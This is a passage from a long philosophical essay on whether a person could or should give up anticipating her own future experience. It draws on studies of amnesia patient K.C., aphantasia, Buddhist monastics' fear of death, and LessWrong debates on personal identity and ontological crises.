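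Nesov could object to the rows that look safest. Perhaps Anna says she wants Leo to be happy whether or not she is there to see it, but she gets out of bed to make his lunch because she pictures his face when he opens the box. If Sotala is right that the brain's planning machinery gives abstract beliefs less influence on behaviour than expected experience, Anna could lose the capacity to anticipate and still sincerely want everything in those rows, but do much less about it.

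## What do people who cannot imagine their future, or who deny a lasting self, still want?

If Nesov is right that people are wired to choose by anticipated experience, someone who can't picture their future should live as though next year hardly mattered. And if self-concern rests on a belief in a lasting self, people who reject that belief should fear death less and share more. Psychologists have studied both kinds of people. Neither group lacks everything Anna could give up, so each tests only part of the change. A man with amnesia may be unable to imagine tomorrow but still believe he will be there, and a monk who denies that he has a self can still imagine tomorrow.

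### K.C. and the empty room

After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a 30-year-old man known to researchers as K.C. could not vividly recall a single experience from his life, though he still knew plenty of facts and his intelligence stayed average. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After fifteen seconds, K.C. said he didn't know. He described his mind as blank and compared it to being told to find a chair in an empty room.

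K.C. had lost episodic future thinking, the ability to imagine a particular event in one's own future. Most researchers think this ability depends on the hippocampus, a brain structure also needed to remember particular events. The accident had damaged his hippocampus on both sides. Of the four kinds of removal, his condition is closest to losing the capacity. He could still think about the future in words, and nothing in the interview suggests that he doubted he had a future.

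*How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus* (Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie, 2015) describes Pascal Boyer's theory that imagining the future restrains people's natural shortsightedness. If he is right, people who cannot imagine their future should take a small reward now over a larger one later.

Psychologists test this by measuring how much people discount future rewards. If Anna finds $1,000 today exactly as attractive as $2,000 in three years, the wait halves the value of the $2,000 for her. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that K.C. discounted future rewards systematically and about as much as people without amnesia.

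Kwan then tested K.C. and five other people with amnesia. To measure how well they could imagine the future, she gave them a cue word and five minutes to describe an event that might happen to them, and counted the details that belonged to that event. In a separate task, they chose between a smaller amount of money now and either $100 or $2,000 after a delay of between a week and ten years. A computer adjusted the offer after each choice to find the immediate amount that the person valued as much as the delayed one. Twenty people without amnesia did the same task. The money was hypothetical, though Kwan cites several studies in which people discounted real and hypothetical money similarly.

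Each score below is the number of standard deviations by which a patient was above or below the average for people without amnesia. A higher patience score means the person discounted the future less.

| Patient | Detail of imagined future | Patience for $100 | Patience for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | −2.68 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| D.G. | −2.46 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| S.N. | −2.07 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| D.A. | −1.65 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
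| B.L. | −1.43 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| L.D. | −0.89 | −0.57 | 0.69 |

All six patients were within the normal range for patience. K.C., who was the worst at imagining his future, was almost exactly average for $100 and slightly more patient than average for $2,000. The patients also reacted normally to risk when they chose between a guaranteed amount and a chance of a larger one.

Kwan asked them informally how they had decided. D.A. had drawn on his old profession to estimate inflation and interest rates. Most of the others mentioned a gut feeling. K.C. couldn't imagine any way of spending the money and kept saying he supposed he would "put it in the bank".

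K.C.'s answer resembles Anna's written rule about her dental treatment. He didn't need to picture himself richer in ten years to know that $2,000 was worth waiting for. This counts against the strong version of Nesov's claim, at least for money. But money is an easy case, because people can compare amounts without thinking about what they will feel. All six patients had also lived for decades with ordinary memories before their injuries. They may have been following habits formed when they could still imagine the future, in which case someone who never could might choose differently.

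K.C.'s case also does not show what would happen to a person who stopped asking "what will happen to me?" He could ask that question in words and answer it from general knowledge, for example by reasoning that he would still need money in three years. The amnesia studies therefore test whether prudence requires picturing the future, but not whether it requires the expectation that would normally accompany the picturing.

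### What a birthday party adds

Imagining the future does affect the choices of people who can do it. Healthy people become more patient about money if they first imagine an event that will happen around the time they would receive it. Kwan and her colleagues tested whether this works for people with amnesia, and *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* also describes the experiment. Each participant named a real or plausible event for every delay, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month, often with the help of a diary. S.N.'s mother had to supply several of his. The participants then imagined each event as well as they could before choosing between the amounts of money.

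The cues made the comparison group more patient on average. They also had a normal effect on most of the patients, including D.G., who was nearly as bad as K.C. at imagining the future. K.C. responded least, with a score 1.76 standard deviations below average. But the effect varied a lot even among people without amnesia, and the cues made a few of them less patient.

Palombo and colleagues had run a similar experiment with other patients and got a different result. They asked people to imagine a specific scene, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month's time. The controls became more patient, but the people with amnesia chose as they had before. Among the controls, those who described the scene in more sensory detail changed their choices more.

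The two groups of patients were similar in age and severity of memory loss, so the cues most likely explain the difference. A person can know that their granddaughter's birthday is coming, and that they want to be generous for it, without imagining the party. They would find it harder to know such things about an invented evening at a bar. Palombo and colleagues find this explanation intriguing but point out that Kwan and colleagues didn't ask their patients what they were thinking when they saw the cues.

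If the explanation is right, a good diary could replace some of what anticipation does for Anna. Reading that Leo finishes school in June might make her save for it, whether or not she can picture him on the stage. She would do worse with possibilities she had no settled feelings about, because she couldn't try them out in her imagination.

### Dread without a picture

Loewenstein's model implies that someone who can't imagine a bad event at all would not want to get it over with. *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus* (Patt, Strang and Verfaellie, 2024) tested a similar prediction. People usually discount losses less than gains. They are keen to get $100 now instead of later but less keen to put off losing $100. A leading explanation is that people dread a loss while they wait for it, which cancels part of the advantage of putting it off.

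Six people with amnesia and fourteen controls chose between losing $100 after a delay of up to five years and losing a different amount immediately. The immediate loss could be as high as $150, so participants could choose to lose more to get it over with. The researchers expected the usual gap between how people treat delayed losses and delayed gains to be smaller in the people with amnesia, but it was about as large as in the controls. The people with amnesia were also more averse to losses overall, but this didn't account for the result.

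Patt and colleagues conclude that people can take dread into account by using what they know about themselves. For example, Anna might know that an unpaid bill bothers her and pay it early without imagining a month of worry. But we would expect the same result if dread had little to do with the gap. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it measured choices and not how anyone felt while waiting. With so few patients, it could also have missed a small or moderate difference. Losing $100 on a computer screen is also very different from having a root canal.

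Regret raises a similar question. Suppose Anna prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances are a quarter as large, she must choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and she may now prefer the $4,000. Many people switch like this, which violates standard decision theory. One explanation is that they imagine how much they would regret giving up a certain prize and winning nothing. If so, people who can't imagine their own futures should choose consistently. *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, by Craver, Cova and colleagues, reports that the inconsistency appeared in them too. So losing the ability to anticipate her future probably wouldn't make Anna's choices more consistent.

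### Learning what waiting is like

The patients' choices do differ from other people's when they experience the delay and the reward themselves. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, let seven people with amnesia and sixteen controls choose between seeing a photograph at once with thick black lines across it and waiting up to 25 seconds to see all of it. The same patients made ordinary choices about hypothetical money.

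With the photographs, the patients gave too little weight to the delay. They kept choosing to wait as the waits got longer, while the controls increasingly settled for the covered picture. The patients were unusually willing to wait, contrary to the view that they were trapped in the present. The researchers suggest that people doing this task have to work out the value of each option as they go, by combining their experiences of waiting and looking and drawing on them when they choose again. With hypothetical money, they can rely on preferences they already have.

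Something similar may explain the patients' trouble with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players have to learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay off in the long run. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that people with hippocampal damage never developed the usual preference for the good decks, but didn't come to prefer the risky ones either. *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person with episodic amnesia*, by Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, also provides evidence against the idea that such people are reckless.

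These failures may come from the patients' memory loss rather than their inability to imagine the future. Anna would keep her memories if she lost only the capacity to anticipate. She could remember that the last half-hour in the waiting room was unbearable and book an earlier appointment, which K.C. couldn't have done. So it would be unfair to judge a life without anticipation by how the patients live. Kwan chose people whose cognitive problems had kept them from full-time work, and their memory loss would explain that even if they could have imagined the future.

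Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, does make people shortsighted. *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought* (Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues, 2022) notes that people with this damage discount future money abnormally steeply, possibly because they have trouble orienting themselves towards the future at all or working out what things are worth. The study tested whether patients still think of distant events in more general terms than near ones, as most people do. For example, most people think of "making a list" as "writing things down" if they will do it today and as "getting organized" if they will do it next year. Most of the 21 patients, 8 with damage to the hippocampal system and 13 with prefrontal damage, still had this habit, including people who were bad at imagining the future. Some of those with prefrontal damage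 had lost it.

The sense that next year is further off than tomorrow seems to be separate from the ability to picture either. Losing that sense would hurt a planner more than losing the ability to picture the future.

However, the review *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that among people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment, those who are worse at imagining future events discount the future more steeply. But these diseases damage many parts of the brain at once, which could cause both problems. *The Role of Prospection in Steep Temporal Reward Discounting in Gambling Addiction* found no such link among gamblers or a comparison group. The gamblers were more impatient than the comparison group but could imagine the future just as well.

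### Healthy people without pictures

Some people with healthy brains have never been able to form mental images, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. The same year, Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and others described three healthy adults with what they called severely deficient autobiographical memory. These adults managed well in daily life and knew what had happened to them, but they couldn't relive any of it.

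Both conditions resemble losing the capacity, without the general memory loss that complicates K.C.'s case. In a large survey that Alexei Dawes and colleagues published in 2020, people with aphantasia reported less vivid memories and more difficulty imagining future events than other people did. They may still expect an event to happen to them. An aphantasic Anna would know that the dentist was going to drill her tooth, and might describe the sensation in words, but she would not picture the scene.

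Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson (2021) had people read frightening stories in the dark while electrodes measured how much their skin sweated. Readers with ordinary imagery reacted increasingly strongly as the stories went on. Those with aphantasia hardly reacted, though frightening photographs affected them about as much as they affected the others. Imagery seems to turn a description of something bad into a bodily feeling about it. If so, Anna could lose much of the physical side of her dread and still know that she wanted sedation. The experiment didn't test whether readers would act on such knowledge by giving something up to avoid what they had read about.

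Aphantasia doesn't seem to ruin people's lives. A 2023 study by Merlin Monzel and colleagues concluded that it generally shouldn't count as a disorder, although a sizeable minority of those who had it said it distressed them. Much of this research relies on volunteers who had already recognised themselves in a description of the condition, and who may be more troubled by it, or more curious about it, than others who have it.

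These people also never had to give anything up, so someone who has always planned holidays without picturing them has nothing to compare that with. They can show Anna that a good life is possible without mental pictures of the future, but not whether she would think she had lost much. She would be judging by what she values now, which includes lying awake the night before a trip and picturing the beach.

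### The monks who feared death most

Buddhist monks in the Tibetan tradition learn that the self is an illusion, so they are the obvious people to ask about giving up the further-fact belief. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether rejecting the self brings the concern for others that Śāntideva recommended and the easier view of death that Parfit reported. The survey covered Tibetan monastics at two places in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of them Christian or nonreligious. The researchers also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

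To find out whether the monastics believed the doctrine, the researchers asked people how connected they would be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether people had a core self that never changes. The monastics rejected both kinds of continuity far more firmly than anyone else, and all of them answered zero to the five-year question.

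The study measured fear of death with a standard questionnaire, part of which concerns the destruction of the self. For example, participants rated the statement that dying in a year's time frightened them because of the loss of the self. The researchers expected the monastics to be the least afraid.

In another question, participants imagined that they would die in six months unless they took the only dose of a medicine, which would give them six more months. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. They said whether they would keep the dose if it would give the stranger one more month of life, two months, and so on up to more than five years. The last column shows how many would have kept it in every case.

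| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 3.0 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52 | 3.0 | 3.6 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Americans | 79 | 5.5 | 3.1 (Christian), 3.3 (nonreligious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (nonreligious) |

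The people who most firmly denied having a self were the most afraid of losing it and the least willing to give up six months of life for a stranger, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The scholars thought a good Buddhist should score about 2.2 for fear of losing the self. The monastics scored 5.7, even though 95% of them said they used the doctrine of no self to reassure themselves about death.

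A person who gave her own future no priority would give the stranger the medicine whenever the stranger would gain more than six months from it. Even among the Americans and Hindus, between a quarter and a third wouldn't give it up when the stranger would gain ten times as much as they would. So people in all these groups gave their own future strong priority, and rejecting the self didn't weaken it.

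Several explanations would make the result less surprising. The monastics may have been more honest than everyone else about what they would do with the medicine, though the researchers see no good reason to think so. They may also have thought that a monastic's life does more good than a randomly chosen stranger's, which could explain why they kept the medicine but not why they were afraid. A weaker belief in life after death would explain the fear, but the monastics believed in an afterlife no less than the other religious groups did. General anxiety about death might also explain it, but their total scores for fear of death were similar to most other groups', and only their fear of losing the self stood out.

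Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believed the doctrine without feeling it. Like everyone else, monks remember their past and imagine their future from the inside, which makes it seem to them that they were there and will be there. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that people get from bad philosophy, which argument can remove, and an innate one that only long meditation can remove. The researchers also guess at why the monastics feared death even more than people who had never heard the doctrine. Training may have destroyed their confidence that a self passes from one life to the next, but not the feeling of being one self in this life, so death would be the end of the only self they could feel.

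This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that learning the doctrine made anyone more afraid. Monks differ from American internet users in many other ways, and from lay Tibetans in some. If imagining the past and future from the inside sustains the fear, K.C.'s amnesia should have left him with unusually little of it, but the experiments on how he valued money didn't measure his fear.

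For Anna, the survey mostly confirms that any of the four removals can happen without the others. A monk can reject the further-fact belief on every questionnaire and still want the medicine for himself. Even if an argument about personal identity changes what Anna says, she shouldn't expect it to change what she wants. But the survey doesn't show what would happen if she really lost the belief, because it is doubtful that any of the participants had lost it.

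### When the sense of self fades

None of the participants in *Death and the Self* had meditated for long enough to count as experienced. In 2025, Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues published a study of 38 experienced meditators who had taken part in a project on dissolving the sense of self. In earlier work, they had used magnetic recordings of brain activity to argue that the brain defends against thoughts of death by treating death as something that happens to other people. They gave the meditators the same test, which pairs images of faces with words about death, and didn't find the usual defence. Meditators whose brain responses suggested greater acceptance of death also tended to have pleasanter experiences when their sense of self dissolved.

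This fits the Buddhist claim that practice succeeds where doctrine fails. But the researchers inferred acceptance from a brain response lasting a fraction of a second, which is very different from a decision about medicine. People already at ease with death may also be more likely to start meditating, or to continue for years.

Psychedelic drugs can produce a similar loss of self in an afternoon. Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2016) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 51 people with life-threatening cancer who were depressed or anxious. They were less depressed and less anxious about death after a high dose than after a very low one, and for most the improvement lasted at least six months. Those who reported the most intense mystical experiences on a questionnaire tended to improve most.

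On the questionnaire, such an experience includes a feeling of unity with everything, but also joy, awe and a conviction of having met something ultimately real. Any of these might comfort a person who is dying. Some participants may have feared death less because they came to believe that some part of them would survive it, which is nearly the opposite of giving up the self. Most people can also tell a strong dose of psilocybin from a weak one, so participants' expectations probably helped too.

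If the loss of self does explain the relief, these states would come closest to removing the further-fact belief as people feel it, and perhaps, for a few hours, the priority they give themselves too. Afterwards the participants went home, made appointments and presumably kept looking after themselves. A person who lost the fear but kept the prudence would have benefited. But a lower score for fear of death doesn't show whether someone would still rather have the only dose of a painkiller than let another person have it.

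### Feeling closer to an older self

The monastics answered the questions about connectedness on a scale that Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had developed to study saving. Bartels and Urminsky thought people are impatient partly because the person who will benefit from waiting seems like somebody else. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), they persuaded some people that their identities were about to change a great deal, and others that their identities would stay much the same. Those who expected to change were less willing to wait for a larger reward.

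This is close to the discount rate Parfit defended for weaker psychological links. It weakens the priority people give their own future, but only slightly and only during the experiment. It need not change their belief that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. A student who expects to be a very different person at thirty can still be sure that she will be the one paying off the debt.

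Parfit also hoped that people who felt less tied to their own futures would care more about others. Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols found some support for this in *Selfless Giving* (2013). People who expected to change more, or whom the researchers had led to expect it, gave more of their money to charity. So feeling less connected to one's future self can mean saving less and giving more. By Anna's present standards, spending Leo's school money on a coat would be a loss, but sending some of it to a children's hospital might not be.

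Nichols also worked on the survey of monastics, where the people who felt least connected to their future selves were the least generous. The studies differ in what they asked people to give, and a few dollars are easier to give up than half of one's remaining life. They also differ in how the belief arose. An American who reads that people change a lot in their twenties may revise what she expects of herself, whereas a monk who rates his connection to his future self at zero may be giving the answer he learned. His answer can't be a literal forecast of his character, since he probably expects to have some of the same likes and dislikes in five years.

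Hal Hershfield and colleagues, by contrast, tried to strengthen people's bond with their future selves. In a 2011 paper, they used virtual reality to show people a digital version of themselves that looked about seventy. These people then put roughly twice as much of an imaginary $1,000 into a retirement account as people who had seen themselves at their present age.

The aged face may have made people feel more connected to the person they would become, and it also left them less to imagine. K.C. and the others with amnesia were as patient as anybody without being able to imagine their futures, yet a picture can evidently make an ordinary person more prudent. The two findings are compatible if most people have a settled level of concern for their future, which they can act on without imagining anything, and which a vivid image raises for a while. If so, Anna would go on paying into her pension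 at the usual rate after she stopped anticipating, but it would be harder to get her to pay more by making her worry about her future.

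## Should a person keep anticipation, translate it or let it go?

An accident left K.C. unable to picture his future, and the monastics who denied having a self were still afraid of losing it. Neither case settles what Anna should do if she has a choice. She could keep anticipating her future even though she thinks anticipation is a poor guide, let it go, or restate what she wants in terms that still make sense when a machine can copy people.

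### Keeping it as a luxury

In his October 2009 post, Dai imagined asking a religious friend why he doesn't give up his religion. The friend might answer that faith comforts him and that he considers it central to being human. He might add that he knows it is irrational, but relies on his friends and the government to keep him from serious mistakes, such as joining a dangerous cult or refusing medical treatment for his children. Dai has never been religious and was guessing at the answer, but he had much the same thoughts about giving up anticipation.

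He saw faith and anticipation as parts of how people make decisions. Both also produce experiences that people value for their own sake, so someone might want to keep them as luxuries after they stopped being useful, just as Anna might keep lighting her wood stove after installing central heating.

Comparing anticipation to faith may be unfair. The friend believes that God exists, and it is hard to keep believing something after deciding the belief is irrational. Anna is in his position only if anticipating requires the further-fact belief, and on Weber's account it doesn't. Her dread may have more in common with being in love, which one of Dai's readers brought up. Nobody can argue a person out of love, and it can hurt them or let others exploit them, but it doesn't depend on a theory that might be false.

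Another reader saw no reason to give anything up. Religious people can agree that they should see a doctor when they are seriously ill, and still be religious. Anna can likewise agree that anticipation would mislead her about copying, and still use it to decide whether to go to the dentist. This does her no harm as long as nobody can copy people. Once somebody could, she would need a safeguard like the friend's to stop her if she tried to win the lottery by copying herself.

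Dai describes an agent with a more thorough safeguard. It makes decisions without relying on anticipation, and runs side computations only to produce the feeling of anticipation. One reader found this idea easy to accept because they already valued the experience of making choices while regarding it as a kind of fiction, but they suspected they had overlooked a counterexample.

The suggestion seems to work for much of what Anna enjoys. If she buys a ticket in January for a concert in May, she has nothing left to decide, and she can look forward to it all spring. She could have bought the ticket by following her written rule, and she would enjoy the wait just as much. The suggestion also seems to work for her sense, as she falls asleep, that she will be the one who wakes up.

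Dread may be the counterexample. Suppose A, the copy with the button, follows a rule that makes her push it. As she pushes it, she imagines experiencing the hour of torture. Ordinary people also act against their fears, and one of Dai's readers remarked that part of the thrill of bungee jumping is overriding them. But a bungee jumper's fear could still have stopped her at the edge, whereas A's can't affect anything and only adds pain.

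If Anna values anticipation partly because it puts her in touch with what is coming, she would have to keep dread as well as the pleasant feelings. Leaving dread out of the side computations would be kinder, since she could look forward to the concert and feel nothing about the root canal. But she would know that someone had arranged for her to feel nothing, so she would have to treat any blank in her picture of next week as a possible bad sign. Her pictures of the future would also start to resemble daydreams, since she would have only pleasant ones.

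### Would anyone miss it?

Yudkowsky thought Dai had asked the wrong question. He replied that people don't decide to give up something like anticipation, but learn more, realise that it never made sense, and find they have already lost it, although there was never anything to lose. He would rather ask whether someone completely confused about anticipation would want to know the truth. His own answer was "Tell me, tell me!", even if he would later struggle to remember why the idea had ever seemed coherent. He thought something similar had already happened to him with the idea of time.

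Dai asked why the human mind should be so flexible, when evolution has so little foresight. Yudkowsky could say only that it had always worked that way for him. He thought it would be hard mainly for people who were told they had to give up anticipation and hadn't seen why for themselves. Dai still thought there must be a limit to human rationality, probably far short of the ideal, and that one person's experience was weak evidence against this.

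Dai's argument makes it likely that there is a limit somewhere, but it doesn't show that anticipation lies beyond it. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to believe that the Earth moves, yet people believe it. They still see the sun rise, though, which suggests that a belief can change while experience and behavior stay the same, a possibility Yudkowsky's examples leave out. As another reader pointed out, even if physicists can remove time from their fundamental equations, clocks still work. Someone who "loses" time in this sense gives up a theory about it and presumably still catches trains. Similarly, an insight about anticipation could remove Anna's further-fact belief while she still pictures the drill and decides by what she pictures. Yudkowsky had just written that he couldn't let go of the question "What will I see happen next?"

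In a 2013 post, Kaj Sotala tried to provide the missing insight by tracing the feeling of personal identity to the brain's planning machinery. He also looked at how hard the feeling is to get rid of. He had sometimes told himself that he needn't be nervous about tomorrow, because the person who wakes up then will be someone else. But this reassurance assumes that there is a relation of being the same person and that it doesn't hold between today and tomorrow. If he had stopped believing in personal identity, the question of whether he would be the same person tomorrow would have had no answer for him, so he couldn't have used it to reassure himself.

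Sotala then imagined such a person wanting to play computer games when they ought to study. They try to compare what they would experience soon with what they would experience later, but they can't do this without a concept of who will have these experiences. A computer might crash at this point, but Sotala thinks a brain would fall back on an old habit while it rebuilt a concept of identity, and then carry on as before.

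Sotala used this to answer a puzzle of Yudkowsky's. If identity is subjective, why can't Yudkowsky declare that only the future versions of himself who win the lottery are him, and stop caring about the rest? Sotala suspects that people can't really come to feel this way. If Yudkowsky managed it, the versions who lost would find that their values no longer applied to anyone. Their brains would then go back to the last arrangement that had worked, and they would be disappointed to have lost.

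Sotala also had a friend who had reached a stage in meditation where the sense of being somebody who experiences things broke down. The friend could switch the sense off or attach it to a flower vase, but it later returned. He still thought the change had been good for him and that he clung to things less, but he wasn't sure how much of this he was making up. Sotala, who knew him in person, didn't find his behaviour very different from anybody else's.

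This is one man's report and a speculative theory, but if Sotala is right, Anna could understand exactly why she anticipates and still be unable to stop for long. Yudkowsky would then be right that a confused belief can dissolve, but wrong to expect the habit to dissolve with it. The monks' fear of death also suggests that the habit remains.

Some people do say they feel different. The commenter under Sotala's post who became much less afraid of dying now chooses by asking what sort of future they would like to see. That future need not contain anyone like them, although they still think it bad that people die of old age. In *What counts as death*, a blog post influenced by *Reasons and Persons*, the writer says they probably fear death less than most people because their identity has already changed a few times, each time so much that it was most of the way to dying. But a commenter on *Lesswrong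 Philosophy and Personal Identity* found the same sort of arguments convincing and says they changed none of their values. This person still wants to go on living, by which they mean that someone with sufficiently similar memories, personality and values should exist. The first two reports don't show that the arguments removed the fear, because people who were never very afraid of death may find these arguments easier to accept.

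### Parfit's consolation

Parfit made the best-known claim that letting go is a relief. In a 1971 article that *So It Goes* quotes, he expected that giving up false beliefs about identity would weaken egoism, the fear of distant death, and regret that so much of one's only life has gone by.

Velleman calls this "cold comfort" and asks why Parfit should feel relieved instead of bereft on learning that his past and future aren't his in the way he thought. But Velleman stops quoting the passage about the glass tunnel just before Parfit says what he gained. In the next lines, which are quoted in *What makes me the same person throughout my life?* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion, Parfit says that other people are closer, and that he is less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. So he felt less alone as well as less afraid, and his comfort came from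 more than having nothing to lose.

Parfit also knew that the comfort might fail when a person needed it. In a variant of his teleporter story, which *Persons in Prospect* quotes, the traveller on Earth learns that he is about to die, while his Replica is alive on Mars. The Replica promises over a videophone to love his wife, help bring up their children and finish his book. The traveller had recently consoled a dying friend with the same thoughts, and he is sad to find how little they help. Parfit argues that the traveller's situation is about as good as ordinary survival, but he doesn't claim that it feels that way.

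Velleman's main objection is that Parfit didn't go far enough. People think of themselves as enduring, which means that all of Anna is in the dentist's chair at nine and all of her is on the tram at eleven. Velleman thinks this idea is incoherent. He believes people are more like a symphony performance, which happens one part after another and never exists all at once. Philosophers say that such a thing perdures.

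He connects this with the feeling that time passes. For the root canal to draw nearer to Anna, the same Anna must be far from it first and close to it later. If only a part of her exists at each moment, each part is at a fixed distance from the root canal and never gets closer. So someone who had truly stopped thinking of herself as an enduring thing would stop feeling time pass. She could still store up pictures of the future, but she would take them to be for somebody else, a later part of the same life.

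Parfit complained that his life was like a tunnel he was moving through faster every year. Velleman's remedy is to stop seeing oneself as moving, whether or not the tunnel has walls. Anna would then no longer feel death coming closer, although she could still regret having a short life. The drill would still hurt, but Velleman suspects, without arguing for it, that people suffer from pain largely because they panic at the thought that it will go on, and this panic would disappear too. Anna would also no longer feel a week by the sea drawing nearer, so she would probably lose the pleasure of looking forward to it along with her dread of death and the drill.

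Velleman admits that the evidence for the connection is thin. His evidence is that he loses track of time when absorbed in a game or a paragraph, and that time drags when he is bored and his attention returns to himself. A simpler explanation is that an absorbed person has no attention left for the time. Velleman is more convincing about how hard the change would be. The arguments of Locke and Parfit have persuaded him that he doesn't endure, yet he says he is nowhere near losing himself in this way. He believes no argument could bring it about, so he isn't surprised that Buddhists prescribe long meditation. For people who can't manage it, he recommends remembering that the feeling is an illusion and paying attention to the present moment. Anna could do both without giving up anticipation.

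### Translating it

If Anna can neither trust her anticipation nor get rid of it, she might still work out what she wants in other terms. In February 2010, Dai discussed this with Nesov and another forum member, Roko. Roko thought the worst problems arise when people discover that they have stated their preferences in terms of things that may not exist, such as souls and anticipated future experience. He thought there might be a series of such shocks as physics and philosophy advanced.

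Dai hoped that people would have to translate their preferences only once. If they extended those preferences to every possible mathematical structure, they would already have preferences about whichever one the universe turned out to correspond to. Nesov objected that nobody can say what "all mathematical structures" includes, since mathematicians keep finding new ones.

Roko objected that the result might have nothing to do with what people had cared about before. He imagined a universe that makes infinitely many copies of Anna whenever she acts, so that every possible consequence follows from every action, with no fact about which copy is her. Anna could still prefer one action to another, but nothing in her old life would explain the preference. Dai thought she could still choose rationally by giving some consequences more weight than others. Roko disliked having to make up the weights,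 because someone who gave weight only to universes that contain a god would then be right to pray. Dai answered that the weights might represent how much a person cares about each part of reality, though he hadn't ruled out that some parts are objectively more important. On this view, Anna could translate her preferences only after deciding how much she cared about each copy, which she used to settle by anticipating her own future.

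Nesov explained why anticipation leaves people without an answer. He compared a person's beliefs to a map, on which many moral intuitions depend on a mark for "me in the future". If there will be two of Anna, she has no single place to put the mark, and the intuitions mislead her. For example, a traveller may agree to use a teleporter that makes a copy at the destination and destroys the original a little later, but the original then objects. Nesov thought the confusion would end only if people stated their preferences in terms of the world itself, including whatever the mark used to stand for. This proposal runs into the formal problems with averages, sums and pointers, but it explains clearly what a translation is for.

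The problem matters to people who want an AI to act on human preferences. In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It would have to replace their mistaken beliefs while keeping their preferences. A commenter objected in 2007 that human goals contain many beliefs, and that if the AI removed all those beliefs, only biological drives that animals also have would remain. Roko partly agreed. He was sure that some of his values didn't depend on his beliefs, but he admitted that others might.

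Anna's dread of the drill is hard for such an AI to handle. If the AI deletes "this will happen to me" as a false belief, it may conclude that she has no special wish for sedation. If it treats the thought as part of what she wants, it will have to decide what she wants when there are two of her. The AI could face the same problem with its own goals as its picture of the world improves. LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological Crisis* warns that such a change might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

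### How bad is the crisis?

The LessWrong entry gives the loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis, in which someone's picture of the world changes so much that their goals may no longer make sense. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai doubts that this counts, or at least thinks it a mild case. Believers picture a world of gods, themselves, other people and ordinary matter, and losing their faith removes only the gods. If they came to picture the world as microscopic particles instead, it would contain no people, and they would have far less from which to rebuild their goals.

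One reader thought Dai had made losing faith sound too easy. Suppose a believer always puts obeying God first, so that the smallest chance of displeasing him outweighs everything else. Their other preferences have hardly ever affected their choices, so a believer who loses their faith has to rely on preferences they have never tested. Giving up anticipation could be similar. If Anna has always based her decisions on what she expects to experience, she may have only a vague idea of how much she wants anything else.

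Dai thinks people avoid the crisis in practice. They keep their everyday picture of the world and consult physics only when they need a better prediction, so they never have to work out which movements of particles are pain or which are the self. He considers this rather clever. Another reader remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it difficult to eat one. But Dai doubts that the method would still work if many people had vast numbers of copies, or merged into group minds with no clear boundaries.

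He also took seriously that there might be no good translation, in which case nihilism would be correct. A reader replied that there are more likely to be too many translations than too few. If we only require the coin-collecting robot to keep collecting coins in an ordinary house, countless sets of goals will work. Anna's case seems similar, since she should avoid the root canal whether she uses the sum or the average, and the two give different answers only about copies. But having more candidates doesn't resolve Dai's worry that nothing principled would select one of them.

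Another reader had already had a similar crisis. After deciding that the universe had no meaning, they were depressed for about two weeks. Then they concluded that they cared about things because they were built to care, and ended up happier than before.

### Throwing out one value at a time

In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Dai (2012) warns against solving ontological crises piecemeal. He criticizes an argument of Yudkowsky's that he thinks is typical. Fundamental physics has no place for a physical object that stays the same from one moment to the next, so Yudkowsky seemed to conclude that it would be crazy to value physical continuity. But pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either. If absence from fundamental physics is a good reason to stop caring about physical continuity, it looks like an equally good reason to stop caring about whether anyone is in pain.

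Dai thinks people naturally value both physical and psychological continuity. A typical person doesn't want to step into a teleporter that destroys them as it scans them, or to have someone alter their brain little by little until they have a very different mind. In ordinary life, people agree about which object is a continuation of which. They disagree about exotic cases, and nobody has a simple definition of continuation in terms of physics, but the same is true of pain.

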